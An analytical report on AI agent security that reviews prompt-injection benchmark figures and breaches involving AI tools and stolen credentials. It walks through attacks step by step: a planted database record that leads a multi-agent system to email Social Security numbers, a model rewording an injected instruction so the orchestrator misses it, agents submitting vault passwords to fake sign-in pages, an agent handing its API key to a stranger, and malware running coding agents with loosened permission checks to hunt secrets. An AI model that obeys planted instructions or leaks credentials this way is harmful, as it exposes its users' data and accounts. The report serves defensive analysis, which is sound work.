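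OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives Astra an average resistance to indirect attacks of 99.79%, up from 96.23% for Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, and the starting figure matches the one TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives for Sol. But OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and measured it with automated attacks from the same programme, GPT-Red, so a different kind of attacker might do better. OpenAI has also dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models score near the maximum.

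Anthropic's figure for browsing is lower still. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If these scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent encounters, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

These rates have fallen quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface without extra safeguards, they succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

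### What makes an attack more likely to succeed

Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 3.1% chance per attempt, attackers would succeed against Sol within 15 attempts about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵), but the measured rate is 20.0%. The gap is larger in an older result. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100, while independent attempts would give 99%.

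This is likely because some scenarios are much weaker than others, so repeated failed attacks in a strong one are little evidence of how attacks would fare in a weak one. A firm whose agent resembles a weak scenario faces a much higher risk than the average.

Attackers who adapt to a defense also do better than those who reuse standard text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro behind a filter for planted instructions. The filter stopped every standard attack, but attacks adapted to it succeeded 8.2% of the time.

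Agents also seem easier for an outsider to hijack when the user's request is open-ended. *AutoDojo* sorted its banking jobs by how much the user left for the agent to decide. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without defences, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open-ended jobs, 23.2% on the middle group and 13.9% on fully specified ones. Permissions for open-ended jobs are also hard to limit.

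Newer models are not always more resistant. *INFUSE* found a rate of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Its 19.6% average includes models as old as Claude 3 Haiku, so it overstates the risk from the best current models.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested GPT-6 models that controlled robot arms, including Astra at three levels of reasoning effort. Planted instructions succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. These percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so there may have been only 11 such cases in each setting. A robot arm also has little in common with an office agent. Even so, the gap between these rates and OpenAI's 0.21% is a reason not to assume that a system card's figure holds wherever a firm uses the model. Across all kinds of attack in the study, the success rate against Astra rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at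 high effort, which fits the idea that more capable agents complete more of the attacker's task.

### A leak through several agents

Some firms connect several agents. In a common design, an orchestrator agent splits the user's request into parts and passes them to specialised agents. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one piece of planted text could lead such a group to leak data.

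The system had an orchestrator, an agent that queried a staff database and an agent that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one containing Social Security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the user had permission to. This is the intersection rule described earlier, and it prevented users without permission from getting the numbers by asking for them directly, whatever they typed.

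The attacker could, however, add a record to the public table. A junior employee might be able to do this, as might a customer whose complaints the firm files automatically. An intruder with a junior employee's stolen login would have the same access. The attack then went as follows:

1. A user with permission to see the private table asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in.
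2. The database agent came across the planted record while answering and fetched the private numbers, which this user was allowed to see.
3. It passed the numbers to the orchestrator with a request to email them.
4. The orchestrator forwarded the request, and the email agent sent the numbers to the attacker.

No access check failed, because the person asking did have permission, so the intersection rule could not stop the leak.

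The researchers used two versions of each of ten attacks, one for an attacker who knew the database's layout and one for an attacker who didn't. They tested every version with each of five ordinary questions on three sizes of database, and repeated each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the right numbers reached the attacker's address. The table gives the average number of user questions per leak, with the range across the three databases.

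| Model | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, no leaks in the others | no leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | no leaks |

Hiding the database's layout therefore gave little protection. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record also depended on the set-up. When the researchers removed the email agent and changed the attacker's goal to copying the private numbers into the public table, Sonnet 4 copied them about once in every 78 to 500 questions.

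The researchers also combined their most and least resistant models in one system. With Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the other agents, the system leaked about once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator never saw the suspicious text. With the roles reversed, leaks were rare or absent. A firm that uses its most resistant model as the orchestrator may gain little if a less resistant one reads the outside text.

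Naik and colleagues warn that even one leak in 500 questions could expose a 100-person company within five days. This assumes 100 relevant questions a day, but only questions from people with access to the private table can leak it. If three of the 100 had that access and each asked one question a day, the expected wait would be about 167 days. The largest database in the test had 100 rows, and in a real one most questions probably wouldn't retrieve the planted record, which would make the wait longer still. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones resist planted text much better. The route from planted record to leak doesn't depend on the model's age, though, and a firm can look for it in its own system.

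### Agents that recognise phishing too late

An agent can also give away a credential without any planted instructions. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes SCAM, a benchmark from the password manager company 1Password that tested eight models in 30 simulated workplace scenarios. The agents had email, a web browser, a password vault and the ability to fill in forms. In most scenarios, the user made a reasonable request that led the agent into danger, such as opening a document behind a fake sign-in page.

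In that scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the link, took the real password from the vault and submitted it to the fake page. It warned the user only afterwards that the address didn't belong to the company. Its average safety score of 92% was the highest of the eight models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, 35%. Models earn points for warnings and refusals, so the scores aren't the share of attacks that failed. Without extra guidance, every model made at least one critical error, such as leaking a password, in every run.

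In Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, Meller says that every leading model can identify a phishing page when asked. He cites a 2024 study in which 98.7% of the sites that GPT-4 labelled as phishing really were. However, an agent may not check the address before it acts, so a high score at recognising phishing is weak evidence that it will handle passwords safely.

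All eight models failed one scenario in every run. A user asked the agent to forward meeting notes to a colleague, and the models did so without comment even though the notes contained database passwords and access keys. Many employees would do the same, so credentials can leak through ordinary work.

1Password then gave the models about 1,200 words of general security advice, and every model improved. In one place Meller says total critical errors fell from 65 to 2, and in another from 287 to 10. He doesn't explain the difference, but the drop is about 97% either way. Some of the improvement may be specific to the benchmark, because the same company wrote the advice and the test, and the advice includes a rule to check a link's address before opening it, which is what the sign-in scenario required. The models are also from February 2026 or earlier.

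*Phishing for Agents* describes an older test at Columbia University in which each agent that reached a malicious website gave up the user's card details in all ten trials. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026), which reports a test by the identity company Okta, also found that agents sometimes disclosed stored credentials. It advised firms to limit what agents can access, since agents can't reveal secrets they don't have.

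### A shared secret and a powerful agent at ServiceNow

Large firms use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets, equipment orders and similar requests. In October 2025 AppOmni, a security company, found a way for someone without an account to become an administrator of a ServiceNow customer's system. It named the flaw BodySnatcher and published the details in January 2026.

The outsider got in because of a weak credential. ServiceNow had let outside AI agents connect to its chatbot, and had protected the connection with a secret that was the same for every customer. Once a program presented the secret, the chatbot matched the program to an employee's account with only an email address as proof of identity. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator in the chat.

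AppOmni considered this fault a fairly small risk by itself. An intruder could send support staff misleading messages in someone else's name, but couldn't see the replies.

An example agent that ServiceNow supplied with its AI product made the risk serious. The agent could create records in any table, including those that list users and their roles. Through the chatbot, an outsider posing as an administrator could get the agent to create a new account and give it the administrator role. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the outsider could confirm while posing as the administrator.

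Both sets of permissions in the intersection rule were too large. The agent could write anywhere, and the chatbot had accepted a stranger as a user with full permissions. Even an agent that checked its user's permissions correctly would have obeyed the stranger, who appeared to have them.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the shared secret and removing the example agent. Cloud customers didn't need to do anything, but firms that ran their own copies had to install an update. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known attacks using the flaw. The public vulnerability record, as GCVE reproduces it, classes the fault as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which fits the agent better than it fits the weak login check.

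AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, warns that customers may have built equally powerful agents of their own. It also found that an agent could run through this route as long as it was switched on, even if the customer had never connected it to a chat channel. A customer that counts only the agents its staff use would miss such an agent.

### A default identity in Google's Vertex AI

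Vertex AI is Google's cloud platform for building and running AI systems, including agents. *Double Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, examines the default identity Google gave an agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported the findings in March.

The researchers built an agent with a tool that revealed this identity's credentials, then deployed it in their own test project. The credentials let them read all the project's data in Google's cloud storage and download Google's restricted software images, which contained the company's own code for running agents.

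The default identity had much more access than a simple agent needs, and code inside the agent could obtain the identity's credentials and use them elsewhere. Leaking the credentials would have done little damage if the identity's access had been narrow. Even with broad access, an intruder who could not extract the credentials would have had to work through the agent.

A third fault was that the agent's token had scopes covering Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit those scopes. This did no harm because Google also requires a separate permission for those services, which the identity lacked by default. If an administrator later granted that permission for another reason, the scopes would already allow the access.

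The researchers began with permission to deploy an agent in the project, so the work doesn't show that a complete outsider could get in. An intruder would need a developer's account or would have to persuade a developer to install a ready-made agent with a hidden function. Unit 42 considers the second route a realistic danger because developers freely share ready-made agents.

Google changed how developers deploy agents, so the original demonstration may no longer work. It also revised its documentation to explain which identities Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers replace the default identity with one that has only the permissions their agent needs. Google told the researchers that other controls prevent the default identity from altering Google's production software. Unit 42 doesn't report that Google reduced the default identity's permissions, so agents that still use it may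 have broad access.

XM Cyber had earlier found other ways for someone with few permissions in Vertex AI to take over its powerful default identities. Google replied that the services were "working as intended", but such defaults can still give a low-level account a path to data that nobody meant it to have.

### How much of the harm comes from the model

One way to separate the model from its permissions is to change each in turn and ask whether the attack would still work.

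| Test | With a model that never follows planted instructions | With narrower permissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OMNI-LEAK | No leak | No leak by email if the agents can't write to outside addresses, but they might copy the data somewhere public |
| 1Password's fake sign-in page | Password still leaks, because there were no planted instructions | No leak if the agent can't open the vault |
| BodySnatcher | Attack still works | Misleading messages to support staff only |
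| Vertex AI | Attack still works | Access only to what the agent needs |

The model played almost no part in the two product flaws. ServiceNow's agent carried out a request that appeared to come from an administrator, and in Vertex AI any ordinary program with the same identity could have taken the data. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped either company. In OMNI-LEAK, the leak rate ranged from one every few questions to none, depending on the model, although permissions still determined what data could leak.

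When harm depends on both how easily an agent can be hijacked and how much it can access, the harm can't be divided into fixed shares between the two. Suppose an agent can read 10,000 customer records and send them out, and a persistent outsider has a 20% chance of hijacking it, similar to Sol's rate within 15 attempts. The expected loss is 2,000 records. Switching to a model with Opus 5's 2% rate reduces this to 200, and so does limiting the agent to 1,000 records. Doing both reduces it to 20. Whichever change the firm makes first reduces the expected loss by 1,800 records, and the second reduces it by only 180.

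When a hijacking succeeds, the firm with the better model loses all 10,000 records, while the firm with narrower permissions loses 1,000. A firm that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one should cut permissions first, even though the two changes have equal expected losses.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker is an outsider without a login. An intruder signed in as Ruth doesn't have to hijack the agent, so a 2% hijacking rate offers almost no protection. The firm has to rely instead on limits to what Ruth and the agent are permitted to do, and on any approvals that must come from someone else. Hijacking benchmarks don't measure this case because they treat the user's own requests as legitimate.

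## Breaches that began with credentials stolen from AI vendors

An intruder who has an AI tool's tokens may not need the AI itself. In two large breaches, someone broke into a company that supplied an AI tool and stole the tokens that connected the tool to other people's data. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, lost the tokens behind its Drift chatbot in 2025. Context.ai, which makes AI tools for office work, lost tokens in early 2026, and one of them led an intruder into Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications for other firms.

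### How the intruder got Drift's tokens

Drift puts an AI chatbot on a company's website and turns conversations with visitors into sales leads. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers and support requests. Salesloft stored the OAuth tokens for these connections.

The break-in started in Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code. Mandiant, the Google incident response firm that investigated for Salesloft, dates the intrusion from 22 March 2025, according to the summary in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The intruder used personal access tokens, which let a program act in a GitHub account on its owner's behalf, to copy code and search for secrets. They took some secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs. Between March and June they also added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They then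 got into Drift's account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and took the tokens for customers' connections. The first known theft of customers' data came on 8 August.

Salesloft hasn't explained how the intruder got the GitHub tokens or entered the AWS account. The intruder may have entered the account with one of the stolen secrets, and Salesloft later replaced secrets it found in its code, but neither company has confirmed that the intruder got in this way.

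CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* criticises Salesloft for not explaining why it kept OAuth tokens in the cloud. The reason may simply be that Drift's servers needed the tokens to function. It is harder to see why one break-in exposed every customer. Tyler McLellan of Google's threat research team says in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the intruder access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

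### The export from Salesforce

The intruder used the tokens to export records from many companies' Salesforce accounts until at least 18 August, according to a report by Google's researchers, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). One victim was Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites and used Drift to let visitors to its own site contact it. It published a log precise to the second (Cloudflare, 2025).

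The intruder first signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August, using a credential from the Drift integration, and listed the kinds of record the account held. Over the next two days they examined how Cloudflare structured its support cases, counted accounts and users, and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept. They came back on 16 August to count the cases. On 17 August they copied the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide the theft, which Cloudflare reconstructed from other logs.

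The intrusion lasted about four and a half days, nearly all of it preparation. An AI tool that could explain the account's layout might have shortened the preparation but would have made little difference to the loss. Cloudflare learned of the intrusion only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, six days after the export.

The token had permission to read every support case, and Cloudflare doesn't explain why a chatbot for website visitors needed that access. Salesforce also accepted the token from an IP address that Drift doesn't use. Salesloft publishes the addresses of Drift's own servers, and the export of Cloudflare's data came from an address on Salesloft's list of malicious ones.

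### The search for more keys

Larsen and colleagues believe the intruder mainly wanted credentials. After the exports, the intruder searched the records for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because customers paste keys and logs into them when they ask for help. Some victims reported losing passwords and API keys this way, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* (2025).

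Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the intruder tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare thinks it may have come from an earlier Drift victim.

Cory Michal, the security chief at AppOmni, argues in ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data* that if companies kept secrets in the stolen Salesforce records, the intruder had "very likely" already entered the connected systems. McLellan told CyberScoop that Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in its current investigations. McLellan's evidence is better because it comes from casework, but it covers only Mandiant's cases up to late August 2025.

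Austin Larsen, who co-wrote the Google report, told CyberScoop that his team knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce said that the theft affected a "small number of customers". Neither statement gives the number of firms that lost data, and both may be right, since Salesforce has many customers and Google's figure may include firms whose tokens the intruder never used.

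### What the revocation missed

On 20 August, three days after Cloudflare's records were stolen, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. In its notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce but didn't mention that tokens had been stolen, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out. Salesloft also told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them.

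This was wrong. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's office software for companies. According to Krebs on Security, the stolen tokens covered hundreds of services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Salesloft then advised customers to treat every Drift connection as potentially compromised. Customers who had connected a service with an API key had to cancel the key themselves.

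According to Mandiant, the intrusion lasted until 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline and 16 days after the revocation. Salesloft hasn't described what the intruder did during those 16 days.

Companies that used the Drift chatbot had very different exposure, depending on the tokens they had given it. The security company Sophos had not connected Drift directly to Salesforce, and judged that this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data (*Salesloft Drift security incident*, 2025). The software company Elastic (2025) found that its Salesforce records were safe but that Drift Email had exposed one email account.

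### The "Allow All" grant at Vercel

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. Individuals could sign up on their own and have AI agents build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. The agents could also act in a user's other applications with the user's permission.

Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) reports that someone gained access to the company's AWS account in March 2026. The company says it stopped the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed a customer it had identified as affected and closed the consumer product. It learned only in April, from Vercel's information and further checks of its own, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. Closing the AWS account would not by itself have cancelled tokens the intruder had already copied, because Google's servers determine whether a token for a Google account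 works.

Vercel (2026) disclosed its breach on 19 April, and Context.ai published a statement the same day. The two companies describe the events differently.

| Step | Context.ai's account | Vercel's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in at Context.ai | Someone entered its AWS account in March; no cause given | An intruder compromised Context.ai; no detail |
| Permission | At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All"; Vercel's settings appear to have permitted this | An employee used the tool; nothing about permissions |
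| Entry to Vercel | The intruder appears to have used a stolen token to access Vercel's Google Workspace | The intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account |
| Customers' data | Nothing | The intruder read environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive |

The accounts don't contradict each other, but each company gives the least detail about its own part. Vercel doesn't mention that its Google settings let an employee give an outside application such broad access to a work account. Context.ai stresses that Vercel was not a customer but doesn't explain why its March investigation missed the stolen tokens.

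Neither company has explained how the intruder used a token to take over an account. An OAuth token doesn't normally let its holder sign in as the user. "Allow All" may have included access to mail and files, where an intruder could find other credentials, but neither company has listed the scopes. It is also unclear how the intruder got from the Google account into Vercel's own systems. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests a shared sign-in, credentials found in mail or documents, or another connected tool, and notes that Vercel hasn't disclosed which it was.

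The break-in at Context.ai may have begun with malware. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reports that in February a program that steals saved credentials infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock, which sells data about such infections, calls this one the "likely" origin, partly because it has no record of any other infection at Context.ai. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai among its sources, but Context.ai's statement of 19 April contains nothing about malware.

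Hudson Rock also suggests that the stolen logins helped the intruder get into Vercel's infrastructure directly, because Context.ai hosted projects on Vercel and the infected employee could manage them. Vercel's version, in which the intruder came through a Vercel employee's Google account, is better supported, because Vercel can see its own logs and Context.ai also thinks the intruder used a token to reach Vercel's Google Workspace.

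### From one employee to customers' keys

Vercel's customers store their applications' settings in environment variables, which often include keys to databases and payment services. A customer can mark a variable as sensitive, which stops anyone from reading its value later. According to Trend Micro, this option was off by default and developers had to turn it on for each variable. The intruder could read the values of variables not marked sensitive.

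Trend Micro says that Vercel stored these unmarked variables without encryption. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, says they were encrypted, in a post quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), and Vercel also describes the intruder decrypting them. The difference mattered little to the affected customers, because encryption in storage protects against someone who steals the disks, but not against someone using an account that can read the decrypted values.

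Vercel first reported a "limited subset" of affected customers and later added a "small number" of accounts. It also found a few compromised accounts that seemed unconnected with the breach. It has given no totals. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so 100 affected projects would mean 1,000 to 3,000 values to check, though not all would be credentials.

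At least one key may have been circulating before customers knew of the breach. A Vercel customer said OpenAI warned him about a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, and that he had never stored the key outside Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unverified report.

Someone using the name of the extortion group ShinyHunters offered Vercel's data for $2 million, according to The Hacker News' *Vercel breach tied to Context AI hack* (2026). Trend Micro reports that known members of the group denied involvement. According to TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'* (2026), Rauch later said that the intruder had been active beyond Context.ai and that threat intelligence pointed to malware spread to computers to find tokens, including keys to Vercel accounts.

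Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, after finishing all its repairs. The closing notice adds no findings to those from April. Vercel still hasn't said who the intruder was, which internal systems they entered or how many customers were affected.

### What the intruders did with the AI

In both breaches, the AI companies stored the stolen tokens, which is the first of the three roles an AI tool can play in a breach. The AI belonged to the victims' supplier, and nobody has reported that either intruder used its ability to search or act.

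The evidence that intruders bypassed the AI tool itself is stronger in the Drift case. Cloudflare recorded each of the intruder's requests to Salesforce, and they came directly from ordinary programs, with no sign of the chatbot. McLellan likewise says that the intruder used the tokens to access Salesforce directly. Salesloft also told customers that its "AI Agents are not impacted", but this is weaker evidence because the statement was about agents on Salesloft's main platform and answered a question about whether they would keep working during the interruption.

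There is no such log for Vercel. Context.ai's product included agents that could act in users' other applications, so an intruder inside its systems might have given them instructions, though one who already had the tokens would have had little reason to. Context.ai hasn't published records of what its agents did during the break-in, so outsiders can't rule out that an intruder used them.

A victim can see what someone did with a stolen token in its own systems, but not how the vendor lost it. The vendor may know how it lost the token, but not what the thief did with it elsewhere. Both have to answer to customers and may face lawsuits, and their early statements can be wrong. For example, Salesloft claimed for about a week that only Salesforce users were at risk. Security companies make mistakes too. Trend Micro first estimated that the Vercel intrusion began in June 2024 and lasted 22 months,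 then cut the duration to two months.

Rauch wrote that he strongly suspected the intruders' own use of AI had "significantly accelerated" them at Vercel, because they moved so fast and knew its product so well. Vercel's official account mentions their speed and knowledge but not AI. Trend Micro lists evidence that would support Rauch's suspicion, such as an intruder recovering from errors more fluently than a fixed program would, but presents none from this case. Intruders can also work fast without AI. Google attributes the Drift thefts to a Python program that took data from hundreds of companies in about ten days.

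### Whether another connected application would have done as well

Intruders have also managed similar thefts through products whose AI was irrelevant, as one would expect if only the tokens mattered. In November 2025, intruders used connections belonging to Gainsight, another supplier of business software, to reach more than 200 Salesforce accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026).

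In June 2026 an intruder broke into Klue, a platform for tracking competitors, using a credential from a prototype connection to another service. Klue had abandoned the prototype, but the credential still worked. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that the intruder got into Klue's servers on 11 June and added code that collected customers' OAuth tokens for Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack and several other services. Klue removed the code and warned its customers on 13 June. Three days later, staff at Huntress, a security company whose business contacts and price quotes had been stolen, began to receive extortion emails.

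Some intruders did not go through a vendor. In mid-2025, callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve an application disguised as Salesforce's own tool for moving data. The Vercel employee who chose "Allow All" made the same kind of decision, but was approving a genuine product.

Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) attributes the intruders' access in these campaigns to privileges they inherited from users and applications. On that explanation, a compromised calendar or mailing list manager with the same scopes as Drift would have given the intruder the same records. Identity graphs such as BloodHound's would also show the same path.

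### What AI tools change

AI products may still make such thefts more common or more serious. A tool that prepares presentations from someone's mail, files and calendar needs access to all three, and an agent that acts in them also needs permission to make changes. A thief who steals either one's tokens gets the same access. However, Klue connects to about as many services, so broad access is not unique to AI products.

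The speed at which individual staff adopt AI tools may matter more. Trend Micro says most organisations let employees approve applications with little central review. If each connected vendor has a 1% chance of losing its tokens in a given year, independently of the others, a firm with 5 vendors has about a 5% chance of being caught up in at least one theft that year. If its staff sign up for 20 more AI tools and grant each one access from their work accounts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. The arithmetic would be the same for 20 new calendar applications, so the argument depends on whether people connect AI tools faster than they connected earlier software, and two breaches are too few to settle that.

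When an employee signs up individually, the vendor's warnings also don't reach the employer. After the March break-in, Context.ai informed the one customer it had identified as affected. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, but one of its employees had given Context.ai access to a Vercel work account. A month later, information from Vercel helped Context.ai discover that the intruder had taken the tokens.

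## Incidents in which an AI system searched or acted with exposed credentials

The intruders who stole tokens from Salesloft and Context.ai could use them without AI. In other incidents in 2025 and 2026, an AI system took part, for example by revealing a credential, searching for more or signing in with them. Sometimes the AI belonged to the victim, but more often the intruder supplied it, and a few incidents involved no intruder.

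### METR's exposed agent

In March 2026, an AI agent run by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, revealed one of METR's API keys to a stranger. According to METR (2026), a researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and had put the agents' control page on the internet behind a Google sign-in. An AI had written the page's code from the researcher's requests. A flaw in the code switched off the sign-in without warning, so for several days anyone who found the page could use it.

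METR suspects that the intruder was checking newly registered websites for signs of AI agents, hoping to find keys. The intruder asked an agent for its API key and got it. They also added their own credential to the server so that they could return. Over the next three weeks, they used the stolen key to run AI models, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

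That averages nearly $29,000 a day. METR often runs very large tests, so heavy use didn't look strange. Nobody received a bill, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

The intruder could use the agent because it ran on the server and took instructions. A page that only displayed text would have given them nothing, but an ordinary remote-control tool behind the same broken sign-in would have been at least as dangerous as the agent. A more cautious agent might have refused to reveal the key, but that may not have helped for long, because someone who can add their own login to a server can usually read the files on it.

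The loss was limited because the key worked only for models that anyone can buy access to, and the researcher had no access to METR's more sensitive keys, such as those for unreleased models. METR found no sign that the intruder got anything besides the key.

In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it again, this time using their own AI agents. The attackers tried stolen passwords, requested OAuth grants, scanned new services and sent phishing messages to staff. METR had also accidentally left open a way to query one of its databases, and a bug in it could have exposed unpublished test results. The attackers probed this opening in passing, but METR found no sign that they noticed the bug. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty.

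### Malware that ran developers' AI tools

The Nx attack of August 2025 also used the victims' own AI tools. Someone put malware into Nx packages, ready-made code that programmers download. On each infected machine, the malware looked for an AI coding agent made by Anthropic, Google or Amazon, ran it with loosened permission checks, and had it search for secrets. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) puts the loss at about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

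The agents gave the malware no new access, since both ran on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. They did save the malware's author from writing a good search program, as GitGuardian's test with planted credentials also showed. An AI search may also find a password in a file that a list of common file names would miss. But the published totals don't separate what the agents found from what the malware collected itself, so nobody can tell how much the agents improved the search.

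### A ransomware attack in under ten hours

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which AI agents carried out most of the intruder's attack. The intruder got in through a service the victim had exposed to the internet. One agent mapped the internal network, and others searched the company's code for passwords and tokens. The tokens they found gave access to the system where the company kept its administrators' credentials. The intruder then misused an automated software build process to get keys to the company's cloud account. The intruder also tried to create a backdoor by editing the files that define the cloud set-up, but the company's rules on changing those files prevented it.

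Unit 42 counts more than 50 known techniques in less than ten hours and estimates that human operators would have needed about two weeks. The agents were about 34 times as fast if that means two weeks around the clock, or about eight times as fast if it means ten eight-hour working days. Both ratios rely on an estimate by experienced investigators, who had no comparable human intrusion to time.

Some of the evidence that AI was used comes from the intruder, who described the method during ransom negotiations and had a reason to sound formidable. Unit 42 also found traces of AI use, including scripts that an AI had probably written and files that agents used to pass information to each other. The agents left the victim an 80-page report on its weaknesses. Unit 42 calls the break-in autonomous in one place, but elsewhere it explains that a human set the objectives and made the important decisions.

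The intruder used the victim's own AI only near the end of the intrusion, after obtaining administrators' credentials. With the stolen cloud keys, the intruder ran the company's AI services to support further attacks, which hid the traffic among normal use and left the company to pay for it. This case therefore doesn't support Wendi Whitmore's claim that intruders now start with a company's internal language model. Switching off the AI services would have saved the company some money, but the intruder would still have had the administrators' credentials.

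### From a leaked secret to a key vault

ARTEX, the framework GitGuardian used in its test, appeared on GitHub on 26 July 2026. Its author, who uses the name Autumn-27, intended it for authorised security testing, but Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that intruders began using it within weeks. The author withdrew the project in October, by which time more than 12,000 copies of the code existed.

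According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, ARTEX divides the work among several agents. One breaks the operator's goal into targets that the system can check. A planner reads a graph of everything discovered so far and gives short tasks to worker agents, which add their findings to the graph. The planner then assigns new tasks, and another agent writes up the confirmed results. In effect, the software builds an attack graph of the victim while following it. Defenders' graphs cover more because they can read the permissions directly, but the intruder's graph contains only steps that someone has tried.

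Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) reports that intruders used ARTEX to search public code on GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which let anyone with a copy act as the application. In the fastest case, an agent found a working secret and signed in as the application. Five minutes after starting its search, it was taking data from the victim's key vault, a Microsoft cloud service where firms store credentials.

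According to Help Net Security, a batch of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface, and about 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the right one. A fixed script would have stopped at this error unless its author had planned for it, and a person would have needed a few minutes to look up the correct version.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure describes one observed case, not an average. According to Cybersecurity360, Microsoft attributes that case to agentic software in general without naming ARTEX, though other accounts treat it as an ARTEX attack. The attribution matters little here because any agent with the same secret would have had the same access.

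Both of the victim's faults predated the agent's attack. Somebody had published the secret, and somebody had given the application permission to read the vault. A person who found the secret could have taken the same data that afternoon. ARTEX automates the use of existing attack techniques and, in Microsoft's assessment, "does not introduce new attack techniques" (quoted in Help Net Security, *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, 2026).

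### Guessed passwords and stolen credentials

One ARTEX campaign lets us compare an AI that had a stolen credential with one that did not. Microsoft attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. In October 2026 the group obtained credentials belonging to cloud applications of ConnectWise, whose backup service connects to its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. The group also tried to guess passwords at other organisations.

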